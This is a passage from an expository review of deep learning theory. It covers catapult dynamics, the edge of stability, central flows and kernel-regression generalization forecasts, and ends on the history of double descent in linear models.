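They also conjectured that networks generalize best when trained in the catapult phase. This held in every experiment with a fixed number of steps, but that comparison favors high learning rates because each step changes the weights more. When training at low rates ran for proportionally more steps, the Wide ResNet still did best above the critical rate, but a convolutional network did about equally well at every rate that didn't make training diverge.

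Later work developed some of the theory. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) derived a catapult for linear classifiers trained with the logistic and exponential losses. The result depends on whether the two classes can be separated. The *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) compare the change at a learning rate of 2/λ₀ to a phase transition, because it becomes more abrupt as the network widens.

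### The edge of stability

The catapult happens at the start of training, when the learning rate is too high for the initial curvature. In the model above, λ can only fall when ηλ is less than 4, so training that starts with a learning rate below 2/λ₀ should remain stable. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that ηλ does not stay below 2 in real networks.

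The experiments used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set, so random sampling could not affect the results. One network had two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons and was trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. At η = 0.01, its sharpness climbed steadily until it reached 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, by more at every step, as the parabola predicts, and the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of training, while the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods.

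Cohen and colleagues named the steady climb progressive sharpening and the regime that follows it the edge of stability. They found both in fully connected and convolutional networks, with several nonlinearities, with and without batch normalization, and in a transformer trained on text. Two further experiments tied the plateau to the learning rate:

- When they cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again, and it stopped at the new threshold.
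- Standard (Polyak) momentum, in which each step also repeats a fraction β of the previous one, raises the threshold for a parabola to (2 + 2β)/η. The sharpness rose to that value instead. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the formula gives 380.

Keeping sharpness below the threshold would make training much slower. Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, VGG, at a learning rate so small that training never became unstable, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay stable throughout, a fixed learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished in 329 steps, about 50 times faster.

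There had been earlier signs, all from measurements. Wu and others reported in 2018 that networks trained with full-batch gradient descent ended with a sharpness of about 2/η. This was puzzling, because stability requires only that the sharpness be below that value. Stanisław Jastrzębski and others measured a rise and a peak in sharpness under stochastic gradient descent, and in 2020 conjectured that sharpness increases for as long as training remains stable. In the same year, Kopitkov and Indelman published a plot showing the largest eigenvalue of the NTK flattening out at 2/η. Optimization theorists, by contrast, mostly assumed that the sharpness stayed below 2/η and that full-batch training lowered the loss at every step, and kernel theory implied that the sharpness would not change.

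However, kernel theory was right about the infinite-width limit. Cohen and colleagues found that progressive sharpening weakens as networks get wider. It is also weaker in shallow networks and on easy tasks.

### How training stabilizes itself

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training at the edge does not diverge. The loss is like a valley whose floor slopes gently downhill and whose walls get steeper along the way. If the weights are a distance x up one wall, the loss is about ½Sx² higher than on the floor, where S is the valley's sharpness. This extra loss grows with S, so a step that reduces it also moves the weights towards places where S is smaller. The effect comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which the quadratic approximation leaves out.

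Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, the dynamics are

x′ = −(1 + ηy)x

y′ = y + η(α − βx²/2)

The first equation is the rule for a parabola with sharpness 2/η + y. In the second equation, α measures how strongly ordinary gradient steps raise the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness.

1. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step.
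2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the oscillation grows. With η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 205, x grows by 5% per step and doubles in about 14 steps.
3. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall.
4. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillation dies down, and the cycle begins again.

If we ignore the alternating sign of x, these are the equations ecologists use for predators and prey, with the oscillation as the predator and the sharpness as the prey.

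Damian and colleagues concluded that gradient descent behaves as if it minimizes the loss while keeping S ≤ 2/η. They proved that the real weights stay close to this constrained path for a limited number of steps. In small fully connected and convolutional networks and a two-layer transformer, their equations tracked the measured loss and sharpness through individual cycles. The proof covers only one unstable direction at a time, but real networks often have several. Some experiments, mainly with the logistic loss, also needed a more elaborate version of the equations.

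### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, dealt with several unstable directions by giving up on individual oscillations and predicting only the average path. With one unstable direction, the average path follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where w stands for the weights, ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. They found σ² by requiring the sharpness to stay at exactly 2/η. Only one value does this, and it is 2α/β, the balance point of the earlier equations. With several unstable directions, a similar condition fixes the size of the oscillation along each of them. Below the edge, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to ordinary gradient descent with infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow.

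In the equation, a higher learning rate moves the weights along the path faster, but it also changes the path by lowering the maximum sharpness they can reach. The loss along the central flow never increases. The measured loss is higher because the real weights oscillate across the valley, and the theory also predicts the size of this difference.

The researchers tested central flows on six architectures, from convolutional networks to transformers, using part of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. They started the central flow and the real optimizer from the same weights and measured the distance between them during training. That distance generally stayed small, while the optimizer's distance from gradient flow kept growing once training reached the edge of stability. In a vision transformer with three unstable directions, the oscillations looked erratic, but the theory correctly predicted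 their average squared size along each direction without any fitted constants.

The forecasts get worse in several situations:

- At higher learning rates the errors build up faster. At very high rates real training sometimes blows up midway, which the central flow never does.
- Networks with ReLUs or other parts that are not smooth often depart from the flow.
- With the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers and language models use, the flow is often less accurate than with the squared loss.
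- A very large spike can throw the real weights onto a different path.

Computing a central flow also takes much more work than training the network, because it requires third derivatives of the loss. So far it has been feasible only for small networks and datasets, where it can show that the theory is right.

### Adaptive optimizers and random batches

Engineers rarely use full-batch gradient descent, so the theory has to be adapted to the optimizers they do use. RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, gives each weight its own step size. The stability threshold is then 2 and applies to the effective sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after each row is multiplied by the corresponding step size. RMSProp reaches this threshold even when the curvature is constant, because its step sizes grow as gradients shrink during training.

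The work on central flows also covers RMSProp, though somewhat less accurately. It showed that RMSProp benefits from its own instability. When Cohen and colleagues removed the term that pushes the curvature down, the simulated optimizer moved into sharper regions, had to take smaller steps there, and reduced the loss more slowly.

Sharpness is harder to predict under stochastic gradient descent, which trains on random batches. It does not settle at a value that theorists can calculate from the learning rate alone, and smaller batches keep it lower. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) calls the shortfall below 2/η the stochastic sharpness gap. The gap arises partly because curvature differs from batch to batch. Suppose half of all batches have a curvature of 100 along some direction and the other half 250. The average is 175, which is below the threshold of 2/η = 200 when η = 0.01. But the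 two kinds of batch multiply the displacement x by 0 and −1.5, so the average of x² is multiplied by (0 + 2.25)/2 = 1.125 per step, and the oscillation grows on average.

### Are language models at the edge?

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this wider notion of stability to test language models. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 AdamW training runs, on models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at a range of learning rates. A model is at the edge of stability if the simulation is stable at the run's actual learning rate but diverges at a slightly higher one.

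Cai and colleagues first had to deal with a different kind of instability. At checkpoints throughout training, the Hessian had negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss curves downwards in some directions. A quadratic approximation then diverges at every learning rate, because the weights keep sliding down those directions forever. After warmup, the most negative eigenvalue was at most a tenth of the size of the largest positive one. They cancelled it out before running the simulations.

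Most checkpoints turned out to be at the edge. In one run, the corrected simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate and exploded at 1.2 times. But there were exceptions:

- Small batches kept training away from the edge. In their smallest models, training spent more of its time there with batches of 512 or 1,024 than with batches of 256.
- Lowering the learning rate late in training, as developers usually do, moved models off the edge. After a moderate cut they sometimes came back, and after a large one they did not.
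- Very high peak rates took models far beyond the edge. At a peak rate of 0.04, the simulations became unstable at about a tenth of the real rate, and the final loss was worse.

*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Kalra and others that found progressive sharpening and similar behaviour at the edge in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The paper itself studies Muon, a newer optimizer that changes each weight matrix by roughly the same amount in every direction. For a parabola, when S = 2/η, each step leaves the loss unchanged and exactly reverses the last step. Chen and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters using Muon without momentum, and a version of sharpness suited to Muon still levelled off near 2/η. The steps often left the loss nearly unchanged, but successive steps were far from reversing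 each other. A theory of Muon at the edge will therefore have to treat unchanged loss and step reversal as separate effects.

### What did engineers gain?

Engineers were already using learning-rate warmup when Justin Gilmer and others showed in 2021 that it lets networks train at higher rates than they could without it. Damian and colleagues suggest that this works because each small increase in the rate sets off a small instability that training recovers from and that lowers the sharpness a little. Suppose a network starts with a sharpness of 2,000 and an engineer wants a rate of 0.01. Then ηS is 20, above even the limit of 12 that Lewkowycz and colleagues measured for ReLU networks, so training would probably diverge. If the engineer instead starts at 0.001 and raises the rate by 10% at a time, letting the sharpness fall after each increase, ηS never has to exceed about 2.2, and the rate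 is close to 0.01 after about 24 increases.

This also helps to explain why some of μP's rules turned out not to matter. Standard scaling starts the output layer with larger weights than μP does, which makes the initial sharpness higher. According to Kalra and Barkeshli, warmup brings the sharpness down to a level set by the peak learning rate, so this difference between the two becomes negligible. (Kosson and colleagues' finding that μP itself acts as a kind of warmup is a separate point, about the size of the early updates.)

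According to the theory, a brief spike in the loss can be part of the process that keeps training stable, so engineers need not treat every spike as a fault. But the theory is least reliable for the largest spikes, which engineers most want to prevent.

Attempts to use curvature directly to set the learning rate have been disappointing. The textbook rule is to measure the sharpness S at every step and set the learning rate to 1/S. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed rate of 1/S₀, where S₀ is the sharpness at initialization. The fixed rate clearly performed better, even though it often increased the loss from one step to the next. Self-stabilization suggests that the textbook rule does worse because it prevents the oscillations that would hold the sharpness down, so the sharpness keeps rising and the rule keeps cutting the rate.

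Optimizers that compute the Hessian explicitly have also failed to outperform Adam and its relatives over the past decade, according to the work on central flows. Cohen and colleagues think this is because adaptive optimizers already use curvature indirectly. In a simplified RMSProp with one step size for all weights, the step size at the edge of stability settles at 2/S, where S is the sharpness, even though the optimizer never computes S. For full RMSProp, they calculated a set of step sizes that would reduce the loss faster than the ones RMSProp arrives at. Nobody has yet turned that calculation into a practical optimizer.

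Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate partway through training in models of 22 million and 130 million parameters. The loss could go up at first and still end lower than it would have without the change. This suggests that the first few steps after a change in learning rate may be a poor basis for judging a schedule.

### How much credit does the theory deserve?

The catapult is a strong advance prediction. Researchers already knew that high learning rates tend to lead to flatter minima, so that part is at most use-novel. But the model predicted the critical rate of 2/λ₀, the brief rise in the loss and the return to lazy training, while the competing kernel theory predicted divergence. Lewkowycz and colleagues published the derivation and the experiments together, so we have only their word that the derivation came first. The order matters little here, because the critical rate contains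 no fitted constant and anyone can check the algebra. The predicted upper limit of 4/λ₀ failed for ReLU networks, and its replacement, 12/λ₀, is a postdiction.

The edge of stability was discovered by experiment, not derived from theory, and Jastrzębski's conjecture was a generalization from measurements. Kernel theory failed to predict it because the theory implies constant sharpness, which holds only in a limit that many networks of ordinary width are far from. The catapult model also failed, because its curvature only falls, and in the example above it ended at 1.26, well below the threshold of 2. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, noted that other well-understood models also tend to stop well short of 2/η, and they had to construct a special function that ends just below it, as real networks do.

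Damian and colleagues developed self-stabilization to explain the plateau at 2/η, so the theory did not predict it in advance, and central flows take the plateau as an assumption. But both theories also predict things that were not used to build them, such as the size of the oscillations and the long-term path of the weights. These are strong advance predictions for small, smooth networks trained on full batches, where gradient flow and the quadratic approximation both give wrong answers. Researchers have confirmed that the edge of stability exists in language models, but they have no comparable predictions there.

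None of this has changed practice much. Engineers were training at the edge of stability, with warmup, before anyone had described it.

### Why does the sharpness rise?

Damian and colleagues assume α is positive, meaning ordinary gradient steps increase the sharpness. The central-flow equations take the sharpness and its gradient from the network, so they work whether or not the sharpness rises. Neither theory explains why sharpness almost always rises in neural networks.

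Proofs of progressive sharpening exist for special cases. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that the sharpness of a very small classifier can rise at every step until it passes 2/η. The logistic loss curves most where the classifier is least certain. In this example, training moves the outputs towards that region, so the curvature increases even though the same neurons stay active. This cannot be the general explanation, because progressive sharpening also occurs with the squared loss, which has the same curvature everywhere.

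Experiments have narrowed down the conditions under which sharpness rises during training. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) found that sharpness rises more with more data, deeper networks and larger batches. It found no consistent effect of width, whereas Cohen and colleagues had found one in 2021. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) concludes that each model has a sharpness at which it tends to settle. On this view, sharpness rises only if it starts below that level and the learning rate is low enough to allow the increase. This doesn't explain what sets the level.

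In the lazy limit of infinite-width theory, the NTK cannot change during training. With the squared loss, the sharpness is close to the NTK's largest eigenvalue, so progressive sharpening must come from feature learning, which the lazy limit leaves out. A theory of how features develop in deep, nonlinear networks might explain progressive sharpening, but nobody has derived it from such a theory.

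## Can the theory forecast how well a network generalizes?

A network that trains without trouble can still do badly on new data. Before deep learning, theorists dealt with this risk by proving generalization bounds, which limit how far the error on new data can exceed the error on the training data. The limit depends on how flexible the model is. A match with the training data is unlikely to be luck if the model can fit only a few patterns, but if it can fit anything, the match is no evidence that it will do well on new data. Deep networks generalize even though they can fit almost anything.

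### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with random labels, using the usual settings. A network with 1.6 million parameters fitted every training image and scored 9.78% on the test images, about the same as guessing among ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image but scored 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

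This result makes the standard bounds useless for such networks. One bound relies on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels of +1 and −1. For networks that fit random labels perfectly, this measure is close to its maximum of 1, so the bound allows any test error. Another approach uses uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result of training. It does not depend on the labels, so it is the same for the network that scored 85.75% and the one that scored 9.78%.

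Training can reach more than a small, simple part of what a network can represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that otherwise it should have failed on the random labels, so the bounds can't be defended by assuming that training reaches only simple functions. Techniques that discourage overfitting don't explain the difference either. Weight decay and random cropping raised test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%, and the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with such techniques switched on.

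A useful forecast therefore has to account for the labels. Statistical mechanics provides such a forecast for kernel regression, which describes infinitely wide lazy networks.

### The formula

Every kernel has a set of eigenfunctions, or modes, which are uncorrelated patterns over the inputs. Each mode φᵢ has an eigenvalue λᵢ, and we can write the right answer as a weighted sum of the modes, v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + …. The sum of the squared weights is called the signal power, and it equals the error of a model that always outputs zero.

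Given P training examples, kernel regression learns on average a fraction

L = λ/(λ + κ)

of each mode. The number κ is the same for all modes, and the number of examples fixes it through the equation

L₁ + L₂ + … + δ/κ = P

where δ is the ridge, a constant that engineers can add to the diagonal of the kernel table to prevent an exact fit. More examples make κ smaller. Modes with eigenvalues far above κ are almost completely learned, and the kernel has hardly begun to learn those far below it.

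With no ridge, the fractions add up to exactly P. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) proved this for every kernel and every complete set of uncorrelated patterns. A kernel can therefore get better at some patterns only by getting worse at others.

The expected squared error on new data is

P/(P − ΣL²) × [Σ(1 − L)²v² + σ²]

where both sums run over the modes and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The bracket contains what the average prediction misses, plus the noise. The factor in front accounts for the fact that different training sets lead to different predictions.

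Take 100 modes with the same eigenvalue λ, 50 examples, no ridge and no noise.

1. The fractions are all equal and must add up to 50, so each is 1/2. This means that κ = λ.
2. The average prediction misses half of each mode, which contributes (1/2)² = 1/4 of the signal power.
3. ΣL² is 100 × 1/4 = 25, so the factor in front is 50/(50 − 25) = 2.
4. The test error is 2 × 1/4, or half the signal power.

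*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) separately solves the case where all N modes have equal eigenvalues. With P training examples, the error is 1 − P/N times the signal power, which is the same answer.

If the labels in this example are pure noise, the kernel still fits all 50 of them exactly, but its test error is 2σ², twice that of always predicting zero. The kernel, κ and the fractions are the same as before. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues saw the same behavior in deep networks, and the theory explains it for kernels.

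### Why the target matters

Now suppose that ten of the 100 modes have eigenvalue 9 and the rest have eigenvalue 1. With 54 examples, κ is 1, because 10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.5 = 54. The test error is about 2% of the signal power if the target consists only of modes with eigenvalue 9, and about 58% if it consists only of modes with eigenvalue 1. Canatar and colleagues call the match between the target and the kernel's high-eigenvalue modes task-model alignment.

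With very little data, the small modes behave strangely. Ten examples give an error about 8% *above* the signal power, so having ten examples is worse than having none. The kernel has mistaken the small modes for large ones. Other researchers had already published curves that rose like this. Simon, Dickens and colleagues derived the condition for it from the formula and confirmed it in experiments. (It is a different effect from the peak in double descent.)

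### Tests on real data

Peter Sollich derived a version of the formula in 2001 for a method closely related to kernel regression. Canatar and colleagues obtained theirs with the replica method, and others used random matrix theory. All the derivations treat the modes as independent Gaussian variables. They are not independent Gaussians in any real dataset, so only experiments can show whether the formula is useful.

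Canatar and colleagues computed the modes of a two-layer network's NTK on handwritten digits. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for telling 0s from 1s as for telling 8s from 9s, but the first task had more of its signal in the modes with large eigenvalues. The formula correctly predicted that error would fall faster on the first task, and the measured errors on both tasks were close to the predicted curves. The formula also worked for a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without added noise.

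They then trained an actual network, with 50,000 hidden neurons, on artificial data with 25 input dimensions. Its error followed the formula until the number of examples grew too large for the network's width. Simon, Dickens and colleagues tested networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons on artificial tasks and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found good agreement with the theory throughout. When they varied the width in one of these experiments, even 20 neurons per layer were enough. However, they used small datasets and left larger ones to others.

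The formula also explains an effect that Preetum Nakkiran and others reported in 2020. If engineers stop training after a given number of steps, training set size makes little difference to the test error unless the network has already fitted the whole set. Stopping early acts much like adding a ridge. Early in training, κ depends on the training time and hardly at all on P, so extra examples do not help. Once P sets κ later in training, further steps do not help. Simon, Dickens and colleagues reproduced the pattern with kernel regression on MNIST and compared it with a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The comparison is only qualitative because both the model and the data differ.

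### Forecasts from the training data alone

The formula requires the modes and the target's weights, which nobody knows exactly for a real task. With a ridge, there is a way around this, because the theory also links the two kinds of error:

test error = training error × (Pκ/δ)²

With 100 equal modes, 50 examples and a ridge of 33.3λ, κ is 2λ and the test error is nine times the training error. An engineer can estimate κ from the eigenvalues of the kernel table on the training examples, and then use it to estimate the test error from the training error. This method is generalized cross-validation (GCV), which the statisticians Peter Craven and Grace Wahba proposed in 1978 on other grounds.

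Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested GCV on kernels from realistic networks. They computed the empirical NTKs of residual networks with up to 101 layers, most of them pretrained on ImageNet, and used these kernels for regression on five other image datasets. Over a wide range of sample sizes and ridges, predicted and actual test error had a correlation of 0.979 to 0.999, depending on the dataset. More than 90% of the predictions had absolute and relative errors of at most 0.09.

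The rival methods did much worse. A measure based on the size of the fitted weights ranked the models backwards, with correlations between −0.48 and −0.79, because it grows as data is added while the test error falls. An estimate that used the eigenvalues but not the target's alignment with them had a correlation of 0.08 on one dataset, even though Wei and colleagues had fitted its two constants to the measured errors.

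They also found that the eigenvalues of pretrained kernels fell off more slowly than those of untrained ones. This means that pretrained networks represent images in more effective dimensions, contrary to the common intuition that they use fewer. Pretraining helped because it improved the alignment between the large modes and the tasks.

### Forecasts from raw data statistics

GCV forecasts the error of an already fitted model. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) instead forecast error from the data, without computing the kernel table. They needed the covariance of the pixels, which gives the main directions in which images vary and the variance γ along each one. They also needed a breakdown of the target into polynomials along those directions.

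The central claim is that these polynomials are approximately the kernel's modes. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is a constant, set by the kernel and the polynomial's degree, multiplied by the variance γ of each direction once for every power of that direction in the polynomial. If two directions have variances of 0.2 and 0.01 and the constants are all 1, a linear pattern along the second direction has an eigenvalue of 0.01, and a quadratic pattern along the first has an eigenvalue of 0.2² = 0.04. The kernel therefore learns the quadratic pattern first, even though it is more complicated.

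Karkada and colleagues proved the claim for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. It was also accurate enough to predict learning curves for CIFAR-5m (artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. It worked less well on MNIST and on a table of mushroom characteristics, whose distributions are further from Gaussian. The theory was more accurate on the more complex datasets, which is encouraging for applying it to realistic tasks.

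They also trained three-layer ReLU networks in the rich regime, each on one polynomial. The eigenvalues λ predicted which polynomials would take longest to learn. But the training time grew as 1/√λ, whereas in the kernel limit, where errors shrink as e^(−ηλt), it grows as 1/λ. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long to learn, compared with 100 times as long in the kernel limit.

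### Where real networks do better

The table compares the pretrained kernels in Wei and colleagues' experiments with ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training all the pretrained network's weights on the new dataset. The figures are test errors in percent. "Last layer only" means fitting just a new final layer to the network's existing features.

| Network and dataset | Last layer only | Kernel regression | Fine-tuning |
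|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 on Food-101 | 33.7 | 21.3 | 15.3 |
| ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 | 33.9 | 19.0 | 15.9 |
| ResNet-50 on Flowers-102 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

The kernels come fairly close, but only because the networks had already learned useful features from ImageNet. Wei and colleagues note that these kernels outperform the best known infinite-width NTKs, including those studied by Sanjeev Arora and others in 2019 and by Jaehoon Lee and others in 2020. Kernel theory may work best for fine-tuning. Simon, Kunin and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay nearly linear in their weights during fine-tuning.

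For networks trained from scratch, the gap between the network's test error and its NTK's widens as the data grows. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) found that in realistic settings, the error of finite networks fell as a significantly steeper power of the number of examples than the error of their NTKs, whether infinite-width or empirical. If the powers were 0.2 and 0.1, for example, a thousandfold increase in data would divide the network's error by about four and the kernel's by about two.

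Vyas and colleagues also tested a kernel taken from a network that had already trained on a fixed number of examples, but it still did not match the network's performance. The empirical NTK kept changing through most of training, although earlier work had suggested that it settles after a few passes through the data. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) likewise found that the sum of the NTK's eigenvalues, which is constant in the kernel limit, changes during training in a way that depends on the amount of training data.

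The conservation law shows why a fixed kernel needs so much data. The NTK of a fully connected network treats all directions in the input space alike. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, there are roughly 170,000 cubic patterns, all with the same eigenvalue, so the kernel learns the same fraction of each. These fractions cannot add up to more than P, the number of training examples, so learning half of any one cubic pattern takes at least 85,000 examples. This is true even if the right answer depends on a single direction, because the kernel cannot favour that direction. A network in the rich regime can align its neurons with that direction. Theorists proved in papers from 2022 and 2023 that networks which learn features this way need fewer examples than kernels on such targets.

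An extreme case is parity, which is whether an even or odd number of inputs are switched on. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that for 21 inputs, a kernel of this kind needs at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible input combinations, to reduce the error to a quarter of the signal power. This limit applies to kernels and does not show that other networks can learn parity easily.

### Are finite networks approximations to infinite ones?

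Infinite width may still be the right starting point despite kernel theory's failure to match real networks, since rich networks also have an infinite-width limit. Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to some infinite one, which Simon and colleagues named the Discretization Hypothesis. They compare it to forecasting a fluid's motion on a grid, where a finer grid takes more computation but brings the answer closer to the true continuous flow. Similarly, extra width and depth would improve a network by reducing its approximation error.

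Some of the evidence from earlier sections fits this picture, such as learning-rate transfer under μP and the match between a finite network's weights and the mean-field equation. But as width grows, the best learning rate settles long before the loss does, so networks of different widths can share a best learning rate and still differ in loss. The choice of limit also matters. An infinite network can fit all of a fixed dataset, so that limit can't show how error depends on model size. Theorists who study this question therefore let the data and the number of parameters grow together.

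According to Simon and colleagues, the hypothesis would be false if some effect of finite size gave networks a general benefit that they could not get in any other way. The limits in question include vanishingly small training steps, yet a high learning rate sometimes improves generalization. Finite steps may not be essential to that benefit, because central flows reproduce the path of training at high learning rates with a continuous equation that penalizes sharpness. The "any other way" condition makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can always look for another way to get the same benefit. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely.

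### Grading the forecasts

For kernel regression, the formula is a strong advance prediction. Sollich's version came about two decades before the tests on image datasets, and the formula has no constants fitted to the error curves. It also stays accurate when experimenters change the task, the noise or the number of examples, while methods based only on weight size or eigenvalues fail the same tests. The formula's explanations of early stopping and of errors that rise with the first few examples are use-novel, meaning that these effects were not used to construct it.

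The kernel limit incorrectly predicts how error falls with more data in networks that learn features, and the gap between prediction and result grows with the dataset. The advance prediction of the order in which rich networks learn polynomials is more promising, but it covers only small networks and artificial targets, and the square root in the training time came from measurement.

Engineers have had little reason to use these forecasts. They can measure a trained network's error on held-out examples, which is easier than computing an empirical NTK. A forecast would be more useful before training, when there is no trained network to test. For a network trained from scratch, that would require predicting the features it will learn, but the formula takes those features as given.

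## Did statistical mechanics predict double descent and grokking?

In double descent, the error on new data peaks when a model is just large enough to fit its training examples exactly, then falls again as the model grows. Physicists derived such a peak for linear models in 1990, nearly thirty years before it became famous in deep learning. But experimenters were the first to report grokking, a form of delayed generalization, in 2022, and theorists looked for an explanation afterward.

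### The peak in least squares

The simplest model with such a peak is linear regression. Suppose each label is a weighted sum of p features plus noise of variance σ², where n is now the number of training examples, not the width. If there are fewer features than examples, least squares picks the weights whose predictions come closest to the labels. If there are more, infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution.

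Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the error exactly for independent Gaussian features. Fitting the noise adds σ² times

p/(n − p − 1) if p ≤ n − 2, and n/(p − n − 1) if p ≥ n + 2

The statisticians Leo Breiman and David Freedman had derived the first half in 1983. With 100 training examples, the formulas give these values:

| Features p | Noise term |
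|---|---|
| 50 | 50/49 ≈ 1 |
| 90 | 90/9 = 10 |
| 98 | 98/1 = 98 |
| 99 to 101 | Infinite |
| 110 | 100/9 ≈ 11 |
| 200 | 100/99 ≈ 1 |
| 1,000 | 100/899 ≈ 0.1 |

The case of a single training example, whose label contains noise e, shows why extra features help. The smallest weights that reproduce e are w = ex/|x|², where x lists the p features. The squares of these weights sum to e²/|x|², which is also the squared error they add, on average, to predictions on new data. For Gaussian features, the average of 1/|x|² is 1/(p − 2), which is the second formula with n = 1. With 102 features, the average added error is 0.01σ². With only one feature, x is sometimes close to zero, which makes the weight e/x huge, and the average added error is infinite.

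With many examples, the same thing happens along particular directions in feature space. For large n, the variance of the training examples in the direction where they vary least is about (1 − √(p/n))², which is 0.09 for p = 50 but 0.003 for p = 90. Fitting noise along that direction takes very large weights. New examples vary much more in that direction, so the large weights produce large errors.

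The kernel regression formula contains the same peak. With p equal modes and no ridge, its factor P/(P − ΣL²) becomes p/(p − P), which grows without limit as the number of examples P approaches p.

The largest model is not always best, even when the error falls a second time. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also considered features that the model leaves out, which act as extra noise. One of their cases has 100 features, 40 examples, a signal power of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. If the model uses a random selection of features, the expected error is 1.04 with none, 1.72 with 20, about 26 with 38, and 0.67 with all 100. But if the features are added in order of importance, the best model has at most 40 features. Very large models do best with random selection because there are many weak features and nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

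### What the physicists derived

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak to an experiment that F. Vallet and others published in 1989. They trained linear classifiers on artificial data with the minimum-norm method, and varied the number of examples instead of model size. Another 1989 paper, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (Vallet, Cailton and Refregier), attributed the poor results to the spread of the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix and proposed two remedies.

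Theory followed in 1990, when Manfred Opper and others let the number of weights go to infinity and proved that, in certain settings, the error falls on both sides of a peak at one example per weight. That year, Krogh and Hertz solved the whole course of training for a linear student that imitates a linear teacher in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*. They found that noise in the training updates adds an error proportional to 1/(√r − 1) when r, the number of examples per weight, is just above 1. This error diverges as r approaches 1, in the same way as the least-squares formula.

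They also worked out a cure. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, considered one direction at a time. If the data have variance A along a direction, the teacher's weight there is u, and the strength of weight decay is λ, the error is

(λ²u² + σ²A)/(λ + A)²

Setting the derivative of the error with respect to λ to zero gives λ = σ²/u², whatever the value of A. In a badly sampled direction with A = 0.003, u² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the error without weight decay is σ²/A, or about 67. With λ = 0.2 it is 0.99, slightly less than the error of 1 if the student had learned nothing in that direction. Krogh and Hertz also tried weight decay on a network with about 8,400 weights that learned to pronounce English words, and its error on new words clearly fell.

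Early stopping was another way to prevent overfitting. In *Dynamics of Training*, Bos and Opper calculated the error after every training step, and their curves closely matched simulations with 200 weights and 300 examples. When the number of examples was close to the number of weights, training to the end took extremely long and led to overfitting, but stopping when the test error began to rise took only slightly longer than usual.

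### The rediscovery

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) coined the name "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They first used a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, so training was again least squares. With 10,000 handwritten digits as training data, the test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier was useless. With more features, the error fell below the lowest that any smaller model had reached.

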